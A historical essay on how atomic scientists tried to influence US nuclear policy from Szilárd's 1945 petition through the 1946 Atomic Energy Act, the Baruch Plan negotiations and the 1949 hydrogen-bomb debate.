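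The petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Szilárd had approached Teller, who decided to do nothing. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". He did not believe that anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to convince people that the next war would be fatal, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for that purpose. He also thought that the accident of having built the bomb gave scientists no special say in its use, and that their duty was to get the facts to the public as soon as the military situation allowed.

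Teller gave a different account decades later, saying that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists should not meddle in politics, and that he was ashamed of having listened. His letter to Szilárd does not mention Oppenheimer. But *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) cites a copy, dated 2 July, that Teller sent to Oppenheimer with a handwritten note. Teller wrote that he believed the letter agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "at least in the main points". The two men had probably talked, and Teller probably also meant what he wrote. Later in life he sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which is a good reason to trust the letter over his memory.

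According to Kirstein, Oppenheimer blocked the petition because he thought scientists should not try to influence national security policy. But about three weeks earlier, he had signed the Scientific Panel's advice in favour of using the bomb. He could have defended signing it on the grounds that the government had asked for the panel's advice but not for Szilárd's.

### The poll of the Met Lab

In July Compton also arranged a secret poll at the Met Lab. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how Farrington Daniels, a chemist who ran the laboratory under Compton, took the questions to eight section chiefs and asked them to show the questions to their group members one at a time. Each person put the number of the preferred option in an envelope. About two thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled voted. Daniels dated the vote to Thursday, 18 July, but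 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
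| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Option 2, which got nearly half the votes, was ambiguous. Kirstein points out that people in 1945 used "military demonstration" in several senses. It could mean an attack on a purely military target with few civilians nearby, but it was often a euphemism for bombing a city. On the second reading, Hiroshima was the demonstration, and the three days before Nagasaki were the new chance to surrender. Daniels did not ask the 69 who chose this option what they meant by it, so some may have meant bombing a city while others may have pictured an explosion over an empty harbour.

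Supporters of the bombing could therefore add the first three options and report that 87 percent of the scientists accepted some military use. Opponents could add options 2, 3 and 4 and report that 83 percent wanted some kind of demonstration first. Both sums are correct, and both include the same 69 people. *Unexpected Opposition*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, suggests that someone manipulated the figures to get 87 percent, but simple addition gives that number.

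Whatever those people meant, only 15 percent chose straightforward military use, the option closest to what the Interim Committee had already recommended, and only 19 of 150 wanted to rule out military use in this war. The poll is a poor test of support for Szilárd's petition because none of the five options mentioned telling Japan the terms of surrender.

### How the petition reached Stimson's office

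Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. On 19 July Szilárd gave Compton six unsigned copies and one signed copy in a sealed envelope. To protect the signers' names, he asked that only people authorised to open the President's mail open the envelope. On 24 July Compton wrote to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, and on 25 July Nichols sent the petitions and letters from both laboratories to Groves by military courier. The War Department issued the order to drop the first bomb the same day.

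Groves kept the papers for about a week and sent them on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, to Stimson's office, where they stayed. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, later recorded a decision that "no useful purpose would be served" by sending them to the White House, particularly as President Truman was abroad. His absence was a weak excuse, since a courier had carried Groves's report on the New Mexico test to Stimson at Potsdam within days.

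Several accounts differ from this one. Compton and Daniels claimed in 1948 that the petitions had gone to the White House. Arneson's notes contradict that claim, and he had no obvious reason to invent a story that officials withheld the scientists' views from the President. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The letters Kirstein cites show no such step, and Ord may have confused the petition with the memorandum that Szilárd took to Byrnes in May. The Nuclear Museum says that Stimson was still in Europe when the papers arrived, but Kirstein says that Groves sent them on only after Stimson had returned from Potsdam. Even if Stimson was back, there is no good evidence that he read them.

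### What happened to Szilárd and the signers

Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilárd while the first draft was still circulating. In *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), he asked Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, about a conversation Lindemann had had with Szilárd in Washington in 1943. If Szilárd had revealed secrets to a British official, Groves might have been able to charge him under the Espionage Act. But Lindemann recalled that Szilárd's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilárd had refused to discuss a point arising from their own earlier work at Oxford.

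Groves never brought charges. Szilárd stayed at the Met Lab until 1946 and never worked on another weapon. After Japan's surrender, the Manhattan District, the Army office that ran the project, reminded him in writing that the limits on what he could make public had not changed. A stamp on his 4 July cover letter shows that it was not declassified until November 1961. If the petition's purpose was to put the scientists on record, the public could not read much of that record for years.

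The fate of the other signers is less clear. The Army drew up lists that sorted them into "important" and "not important" and recorded when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the text of the petition online, concludes the Army used the lists for retaliation. Ord goes further and says the petition encouraged Groves to fire many of the signers. Kirstein, who studied the same files, found no evidence of a purge, though he thinks the lists show the Army was still monitoring the signers.

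Kirstein's version is the safest. The Met Lab was a wartime laboratory, so many of its staff would have left in 1945 and 1946 whether or not they had signed the petition, and departure dates alone cannot show why they left. Demonstrating retaliation would require knowing whether signers left sooner than colleagues who had not signed. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to do that work. This suggests the petition may have damaged some careers without a mass dismissal.

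### Why the petition failed

Szilárd's petition came late, but scientists' earlier arguments had also failed. The Interim Committee had given its advice on 1 June, and Byers reports that historians believe Truman made the decision with Byrnes later that day. Szilárd had put his case to Byrnes before the committee's vote, and the Franck Report had reached Stimson's office eight weeks before Hiroshima. Roosevelt died before Szilárd could use his introduction from Einstein, but it is doubtful that Szilárd would have persuaded him, since Roosevelt had already rejected Bohr's advice after hearing it in person.

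Truman did not see the petition because the Army controlled the channel, but seeing it might not have changed his mind. Byrnes had heard the arguments directly, and Ralph Bard, an under secretary on the Interim Committee, had proposed a warning, a milder step, without success. Kirstein mentions a closer comparison, a letter against the bomb by O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project. Truman may have read it, but if he did, it had no visible effect.

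The scientists were also divided, and officials made use of this. Nichols told Groves that "the more informed individuals" at the Met Lab had refused to sign the first draft because they supported the government's plans. Arneson thought the petition was unnecessary because the Scientific Panel already represented the scientists. United scientists would have been harder to dismiss. But the government had decided to use the bomb before most of these disagreements reached it, so the division was probably more an excuse for dismissing the petition than the reason it failed.

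Szilárd's side also had no detailed alternative to offer. In his memoirs Teller wrote that the scientists should have worked out the technical changes needed to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo, and sent them to Truman. Wellerstein similarly notes that the whole project put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into using it without bloodshed. The petition asked for published surrender terms, which would have required nothing of the Army. But it asked for so little that even a sympathetic President could have granted it and still bombed Hiroshima, on the grounds that Japan had rejected the Potsdam terms.

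Ord calls Byrnes's remark about Congress and the two billion dollars already spent a terrible reason for dropping the bomb, but Szilárd is the only source for the remark. Groves's own record of a conversation with the under secretary of war in March 1945 is firmer evidence. Groves said that any flinching from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work or even permitted it. This shows how strongly the project's leaders wanted the bomb used. It is weaker evidence about Stimson, whose main concern, as Arneson recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, was to get the war over with. Stimson might well have made the same recommendation if the bomb had cost little.

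### Whether there was a decision to change

All these explanations assume that Truman weighed whether to use the bomb and decided to do so. Wellerstein (2025) disputes this in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. According to summaries by LoveReading and Lex Books, he argues that there was no official decision to use the bomb, that Truman took no part in what was decided, and that Truman probably did not know Hiroshima and Nagasaki were heavily populated cities. In this account, Truman's one major decision was a different one, which he misunderstood until after the bombing. Wellerstein has argued in earlier work that this was the choice to spare Kyoto, which Truman took to mean that the bomb would fall on a military target and not on a city. Wellerstein's colleague John Horgan puts "decision" in scare quotes in his essay on the book, *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (2026).

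If Wellerstein is right, the petition's signers misunderstood the obstacle they faced. The plan would go ahead unless someone stopped it, so nobody had to persuade Truman to use the bomb, and there was no meeting where a good argument could have changed the decision. Szilárd seems to have partly understood this, because he asked the President to "exercise your power as Commander-in-Chief". Truman used that power on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, when he ordered that no further bomb be dropped without his express authority.

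If Truman really thought the target was a military base, as some historians believe, Szilárd's rewriting may also have done some harm by removing the fact the president most needed to know. The first draft plainly described the bomb as a means of annihilating cities and referred to destroying Japanese ones. The final version mentions cities only when it describes the dangers of a later arms race. The harm is speculative, since Truman read neither draft, and other historians think he knew quite well what he was approving.

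### Burja and Lerangis on expertise without office

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, concludes from the failures of Szilárd and Bohr that only the people who make decisions can "reliably affect" them, as Langosco (2022) reports in *Linkpost*. Someone with prestige, access, expertise and sound arguments may still be ignored. Bohr had all of these when he met Roosevelt and Churchill, and he was then suspected of leaking secrets.

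In his Palladium essay, Lerangis contrasts Szilárd with Vannevar Bush. In 1940 Bush wanted a new agency for weapons research that would report directly to the President. He planned it with other research administrators, gathered support in the armed forces and Congress, and won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. Hopkins took him to see Roosevelt, who approved the plan in less than ten minutes. Bush later conceded that critics were right to call this an end run around the established channels. Once in charge, he refused to let anyone bypass him in the same way. Szilárd could collect signatures, but he had no organisation behind him and nothing to bargain with. He also wanted more than Bush, who was content to run the research and leave policy to the politicians.

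This explains well why Bush was more effective, but it fits the thesis badly. Bush was not yet the decision-maker when he went to see Roosevelt. Frisch and Peierls had even less standing, as refugees with no official post, yet their memorandum started the British bomb programme. Holding office did not guarantee influence either, as Bard discovered. Langosco is not fully convinced of the strong thesis but accepts a weaker version, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. The Bush story supports the weaker version very well.

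Two failures are also a small sample, and both men were attempting something unusually difficult. Scientists without political office have done better elsewhere. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on limits to their own recombinant DNA experiments, and chemists' warnings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But governments had much less to give up in those cases than the United States thought it had in the summer of 1945.

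Burja and Lerangis did write "reliably", and a few successes do not make outside advice reliable. But this does not explain why some outsiders succeed. Frisch, Peierls and Bush were all offering a government something it wanted in wartime. So was Szilárd in 1939, when he held no office but still got a President to set up a committee. In 1945 he had six more years of standing in the field and a working bomb to prove him right, but this time he was asking the government to hold back.

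## The scientists' campaign for civilian and international control, 1945 to 1946

After Hiroshima, the scientists no longer had to reach the President through Groves. The bomb was public, reporters wanted to talk to the people who had built it, and Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. That autumn, scientists at the project's main sites formed associations. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago was one of the first. In November 1945, scientists from several sites founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*, the founders wanted international control and peaceful use of atomic energy, the public promotion of science, and the freedom and integrity of scientists.

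Early in 1946 the Federation opened a headquarters in Washington to coordinate local groups that had formed at universities and laboratories across the country. It also changed "Atomic" in its name to "American", which it explains in *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945* as an attempt to broaden its support.

The movement was never large. *Federation of American Scientists*, an encyclopedia entry, puts it at roughly 3,000 people, a minority of American scientists, but estimates that about 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the Federation's mission. Membership was lower than that support might suggest. The Federation had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, while Ord's figure for scientists on the wartime project is 6,000 to 10,000. Ernest Lawrence discouraged scientists from joining any organisation with non-scientific aims.

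An even smaller group did the lobbying. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the historian Jessica Wang, who found that thirty-odd scientists went to Washington between October and December 1945, where they met politicians, gave interviews and radio talks, wrote articles and made speeches. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says the public generally supported them, partly because Americans had rarely seen scientists active in politics. Their allies included the Farm Bureau and the General Federation of Women's Clubs.

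Met Lab scientists also founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which they edited and published on the University of Chicago campus to warn people about atomic weapons. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, was one of its founding editors. In July 1946 the Bulletin printed the American and Soviet proposals for international control in the same issue so that readers could compare them.

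### The May–Johnson bill

The Interim Committee, which had recommended using the bomb without warning, also prepared a bill on postwar atomic energy with the Army's help. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the resulting May–Johnson bill quickly. It would have set up a part-time commission with sweeping powers over atomic research and allowed military officers to hold the senior posts. Anyone who violated its security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

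According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves, Bush and Conant told the House of Representatives that the commission needed these powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Lawrence and Fermi considered the bill acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. All three had sat on the Scientific Panel that in June had endorsed military use of the bomb.

Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge disagreed. They had put up with military control of research during the war but thought that scientists should be free to share their results again in peacetime. They particularly disliked the bill's penalties. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor, who objected that the bill amounted to a judgement about how best to do research, according to the Nuclear Museum.

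Time's *The Guilty Men*, written during the campaign, reported that some scientists even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, and that the House Military Affairs Committee, flooded with their protests, had begun to overhaul the bill. Another Time report named Harold Urey and Herbert Anderson among the scientists speaking out. Anderson, who had measured graphite with Fermi in 1940, now took the opposite side from his former teacher.

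Closeness to the government explains this split better than seniority, as it did in June, because scientists used to working with officials were readier to trust them with broad powers. Historians usually describe it as a split between senior scientists and the rank and file. That is roughly right, but Urey, who had a Nobel Prize, and Szilárd, who was not junior either, sided with the rank and file.

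Some of the bill's critics, including Szilárd, complained that the Smyth Report had given important information to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that these critics wanted to discredit the Army's management of atomic energy and strengthen the case for civilian control. This was clever politics, but scientists were also trying to persuade the public that there was no single "atomic secret" to protect, and accusing the Army of giving secrets away made that harder to believe.

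### From the McMahon bill to the Atomic Energy Act

In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held up the May–Johnson bill with a procedural manoeuvre. Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, with himself as chairman. Szilárd and Urey attacked compartmentalization at its hearings that December. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill.

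The first version of McMahon's bill closely followed the scientists' views and strongly emphasized research and openness, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a website about presidential control of nuclear weapons. Groves opposed it. He thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small, and he objected to leaving the weapons in civilian hands. He also wanted the commissioners to be part-time, because he expected more eminent people to accept the job on those terms. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946, the House followed in July, and Truman signed a considerably changed version on 1 August.

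| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Part-time, with sweeping powers | Full-time | Five full-time members, chosen by the President with the Senate's consent |
| Military role | Room for officers in senior posts | Small, with weapons in civilian custody | An officer heads the weapons division, and a military committee can take disputes to the President |
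| Secrecy | Strict control of research information | Emphasis on openness | Nearly all information on weapons, fissionable material and atomic power is secret unless the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty for disclosure | Ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine | Lighter than in the final Act | Death |

In February 1946, while McMahon's committee was still considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada whose sources included Alan Nunn May. Public support for civilian control fell, and support for the May–Johnson bill rose. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman responded to the public mood by refusing to back civilian control. They think Groves, who later played down the importance of the spying, may have been the reporters' confidential source, though it could also have been someone at the FBI or the Justice Department. The timing suggests that the scare contributed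 to the harsher secrecy rules in the final Act, though Groves had asked for stronger rules before the news broke.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the scientists the civilian commission they had campaigned for. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's bombs, plants and fissionable material, and could make weapons only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year. Nine civilians would advise it on scientific matters. Its research contracts could not stop scientists from publishing, except where the law required secrecy. Any international agreement on atomic energy that Congress approved would override the Act, which left room for international control, the scientists' larger aim.

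But the exception for secrecy was very wide. The Act created a category, "restricted data", which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. It applied no matter who had produced the information, so it could cover a discovery in a university laboratory as well as an Army document. The commission could release whatever it judged harmless. The FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the commission's employees and of anyone whose work for a contractor required access to restricted data, though the Act temporarily exempted people from the wartime project.

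The Act also barred the commission from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

The Act's penalties were harsher than those in the May–Johnson bill, even though scientists had called ten years in prison intolerable in October. A person who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be executed or imprisoned for life if the jury recommended it. Disclosing it with reason to believe that it would help a foreign country could bring ten years in prison. But these penalties required intent or reason to expect harm, so the Act treated a spy very differently from a physicist who was careless in conversation.

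### How much credit the scientists deserve

The Federation says it was "instrumental" in passing the McMahon Act. In The Atlantic, the political scientist John Mark Hansen also gives the scientists much of the credit. Both claims have some merit, though the Federation has an interest in making its own.

The scientists' influence was greatest in October and November 1945. President Truman, the Army and the best-known leaders of the wartime project supported the May–Johnson bill, and Truman wanted it passed quickly. Without the protests from the laboratories, Congress might well have passed it before most members knew there was anything to dispute. Groves, Bush and Conant could claim expert knowledge that few politicians would challenge, but scientists from the same project could contradict them.

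The protests alone could not have produced a different law. Vandenberg, who delayed the first bill, and McMahon, who wrote its replacement, both wanted Congress to have a say over atomic energy. Vandenberg had failed to set up a joint committee on the subject. The Act created a permanent one, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Congress also settled the questions on which the scientists lost, including the penalties and the military's formal role.

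The scientists therefore deserve much of the credit for stopping the May–Johnson bill and share the credit for the civilian commission with McMahon and his colleagues. They had little success in limiting secrecy once the spy case had frightened the public.

The scientists had more success against the May–Johnson bill than against the bombing in the summer of 1945, largely because the bill needed to pass both houses and a single senator could delay it, whereas the bombing would go ahead unless an official stopped it. The scientists also had allies this time and could make their case openly.

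### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

A civilian commission could govern only American atomic energy. To prevent an arms race, the scientists also needed an agreement with the Soviet Union, and for a while they had unexpected help from James Byrnes. According to Szilárd, Byrnes had told him in May 1945 that the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. By December, Byrnes had found that it did not help in negotiations with them. He adopted a modified version of Bush's plan to exchange information and introduce inspections in stages, at the end of which the United States would give up its bombs. In Moscow that month, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

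The American government still needed a detailed proposal for international control. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that ran dams and power stations. He did so partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. Groves tried and failed to have his own advisers chosen as the committee's consultants. The consultants included Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics and then wrote most of the report.

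The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, finished in March, assumed that inspection alone would not work. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove that an apparently peaceful plant had a military purpose. The report therefore proposed giving an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Any country running its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

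The system would have worked as follows:

1. The Authority would own and operate all the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for fissionable material, including Oak Ridge and Hanford.
2. It would do its own research, including research on weapons. As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, without this it would not know enough to recognise new threats.
3. It would supply countries with fuel for power stations, after "denaturing" the fuel to make it useless for bombs, and would license and inspect the stations.
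4. It would spread its own plants among several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a decisive advantage.

The fourth provision sensibly addressed a government's most obvious worry, that it would disarm while its rival kept the only factories. The third was much weaker. Denaturing meant adding another isotope of the same element, which chemists could not remove. But the report acknowledged that a country could still remove it in a separation plant with a large effort. Other scientists and Groves criticised the idea soon after publication, and it never became a reliable safeguard.

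The report was also vague about the transition. The United States would hand over its materials, plants and bombs in phases, but the report set no date for it to stop making bombs. It did not specify whether the Authority would destroy or keep the existing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think this omission was probably deliberate, because some supporters wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted an international force to have them.

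### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. He brought in friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy, and Truman soon regretted the choice.

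The plan that Baruch presented in June kept the Authority but changed much else.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | International ownership of dangerous materials and plants | International control of dangerous plants, backed by punishment | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Mining and refining | The Authority | Private companies under licence or inspection | National governments |
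| Punishment | No automatic punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left in place | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases | Given up after controls were in place | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, can veto its decisions. Baruch wanted to prevent a country that broke the agreement from using its veto to escape punishment. Critics, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought this would make little practical difference. If the Soviet Union built bombs in violation of a treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told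 the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

Baruch also asked for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal how much uranium it had while the United States kept its bombs and made more. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, said that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up almost nothing.

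Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that had the opposite problem, because it required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own. One international committee would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would check that countries followed the agreement, but both would answer to a Security Council where the Soviet Union had a veto. Historians believe that Soviet leaders expected a refusal and made the offer mainly for propaganda.

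The negotiations continued until December 1946, when ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. Everyone understood the Soviet abstention as a veto. The commission lasted until 1952. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the Authority the plan had proposed, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) points out.

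### Why international control failed

Baruch certainly made the plan less attractive to the Soviet Union, but his language about punishment and the veto was probably not why Soviet diplomats refused it. The first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* concerned the stages that let the United States keep making bombs, a weakness the original report shared. Baruch's language probably just gave the diplomats better arguments for refusing. Some historians think he designed the plan as propaganda, but others take it more seriously, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" to control atomic weapons.

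A related explanation is American dominance more generally. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American advantage. This was a reasonable reading, especially as the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and, with its allies, dominated the United Nations. Soviet advisers expected any international authority to be American in practice. Many American officials did want to keep the advantage, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions.

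Perhaps no American offer would have won Soviet agreement. After August 1945 Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is a late recollection, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but it fits how Stalin behaved at the time. If Gromyko was right, a fairer American plan would have made Stalin's refusal clearer but would not have changed it.

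Better leaders would still have faced another difficulty. Americans needed inspections thorough enough to find a secret weapons programme, but such inspections would also have shown them where to bomb Soviet plants, which some American generals wanted to do. Making an inspection system more reassuring to one side therefore made it look more dangerous to the other.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the negotiations had more than enough causes for failure, so removing one would probably not have saved them. They suggest that success would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet government willing to accept a junior position in the world. Their explanation is more convincing than blaming Baruch alone, but it is still a judgement about a single case, and nobody offered the Soviet Union the plan Oppenheimer had written.

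### Secrecy, public opinion and political skill

One of the main findings of Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the period from 1944 to 1951 is that secrecy damaged the government's own decisions. Groves could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents lacked information he would not give them. Truman accepted his claim that the American nuclear monopoly would last for many years. Bush, Conant and Szilárd expected a much shorter one, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to challenge Groves. Officials who believed the monopoly would last twenty years saw little reason to give up much for an agreement on international control.

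Even the military lacked basic facts. In January 1946 planners working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy can also help diplomacy, because leaders can make secret offers that their voters would punish. In this case, however, it mostly helped the official who controlled the files.

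The scientists had more success with the public, but public support was unreliable. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, yet 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October only 17 percent supported control through the Security Council, while 67 percent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Far more people supported an agreement than supported the institutions needed to enforce one. Public support was strong enough to push Truman into negotiations, but it weakened quickly when the spy story broke.

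The record on the scientists' political skill is mixed. Oppenheimer could shape the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because he was the only member of the group who understood the physics, and because some other members had support in the State Department and among liberal politicians. He did less well with Truman. When they met in October 1945, Oppenheimer said he had blood on his hands, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy. George Kennan, an American diplomat, met members of the scientists' movement in 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

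Kennan's description is unfair to a group that had just helped defeat a bill backed by the President and the Army. But the scientists were better at opposing a published proposal than at anticipating what officials would do next. They had no effective response when the spy scare began in February 1946, or when Truman gave Baruch authority over the American plan in March.

The scientists were also short of time. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, finds that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy and thought into civilian control than into analysing their government's plans for international control. The quarrel over the May–Johnson bill had divided them, which may have made it harder to work together on those plans. In the spring of 1946, few people besides the scientists could have explained to the public why denaturing was a weak safeguard, but many of those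 who understood this were busy lobbying for McMahon's bill.

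## The scientists' influence after 1946

After 1946, the General Advisory Committee gave scientists a permanent channel to the government. Its nine civilian members advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Fermi, Conant and Seaborg were among its first members. According to *A Japanese scholar gives her personal view on J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Nakazawa, 2023), Oppenheimer was a leader in more than 35 committees, councils and research projects between the end of the war and 1954.

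### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The commission asked the committee whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Oppenheimer and Teller's group had studied this weapon in 1942. A fission bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. Because deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding it, only what an aircraft or ship could carry limited the size of the explosion. But the design also needed tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that is easier to ignite, and making it took reactor time that could have been used to make plutonium.

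Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met at the end of October 1949, while Seaborg was in Europe. They recommended more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and continued work on "boosted" fission bombs containing a little fusion fuel (General Advisory Committee, 1949). None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super, although they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

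Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, so it might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States, and that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too. If the Soviets used theirs, the United States could, in their view, do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that holding back would set an example of limits on war.

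The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal depended on other countries. They wanted the President to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could probably detect the test. Their proposal avoided the dispute over inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, although a country could still have done years of secret work before its first test.

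The committee's reasoning had gaps. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) points out that Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built one, but did not explain why, given their confidence in atomic bombs. Several members had also supported slow work on the weapon since 1947. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed the majority statement. Other participants remembered Conant as leading the opposition, and in 1957 Oppenheimer suggested that going along with him had been a mistake.

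### The campaign for the bomb

Supporters had started lobbying three weeks before the committee met. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed an effort on the scale of the wartime project. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, took credit for starting the debate. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez had independently reached the same view. They consulted Teller and others at Los Alamos on 7 October and had lunch with Senator McMahon on 10 October. They told him the Soviets might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war. Their evidence was thin. The Soviet Union had a leading expert on light elements and, because it was behind in atomic bombs, good reason to try something else.

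Teller warned Los Alamos that the American situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first. Alvarez, who was not invited to the committee's meeting, stood at the building's entrance and watched people come and go. Over lunch, Oppenheimer told him that the Soviets would build the bomb if, and only if, the United States did. Alvarez went home to California thinking the programme was dead.

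Rabi later regretted that the committee's members had also gone home, and accused their opponents of breaking the rules by lobbying. The complaint is weak because Oppenheimer lobbied too and, as Galison and Bernstein note, had official channels that Lawrence and Teller lacked.

The two sides also disagreed about the bomb's military value. McMahon told Truman that one Super could destroy 1,000 square miles, as could 143 atomic bombs together, and asked what the moral difference was. Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, thought the Super's military advantage was small. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area, and he thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well against any realistic target. A Super would use up the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making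 its tritium would take the reactor time needed for four more. It would therefore do the damage of thirty bombs with the resources of eight, an advantage of nearly four to one, which DuBridge reduced to two or three to one after allowing for other costs. He concluded that this gain was too small to justify the harm to America's moral standing.

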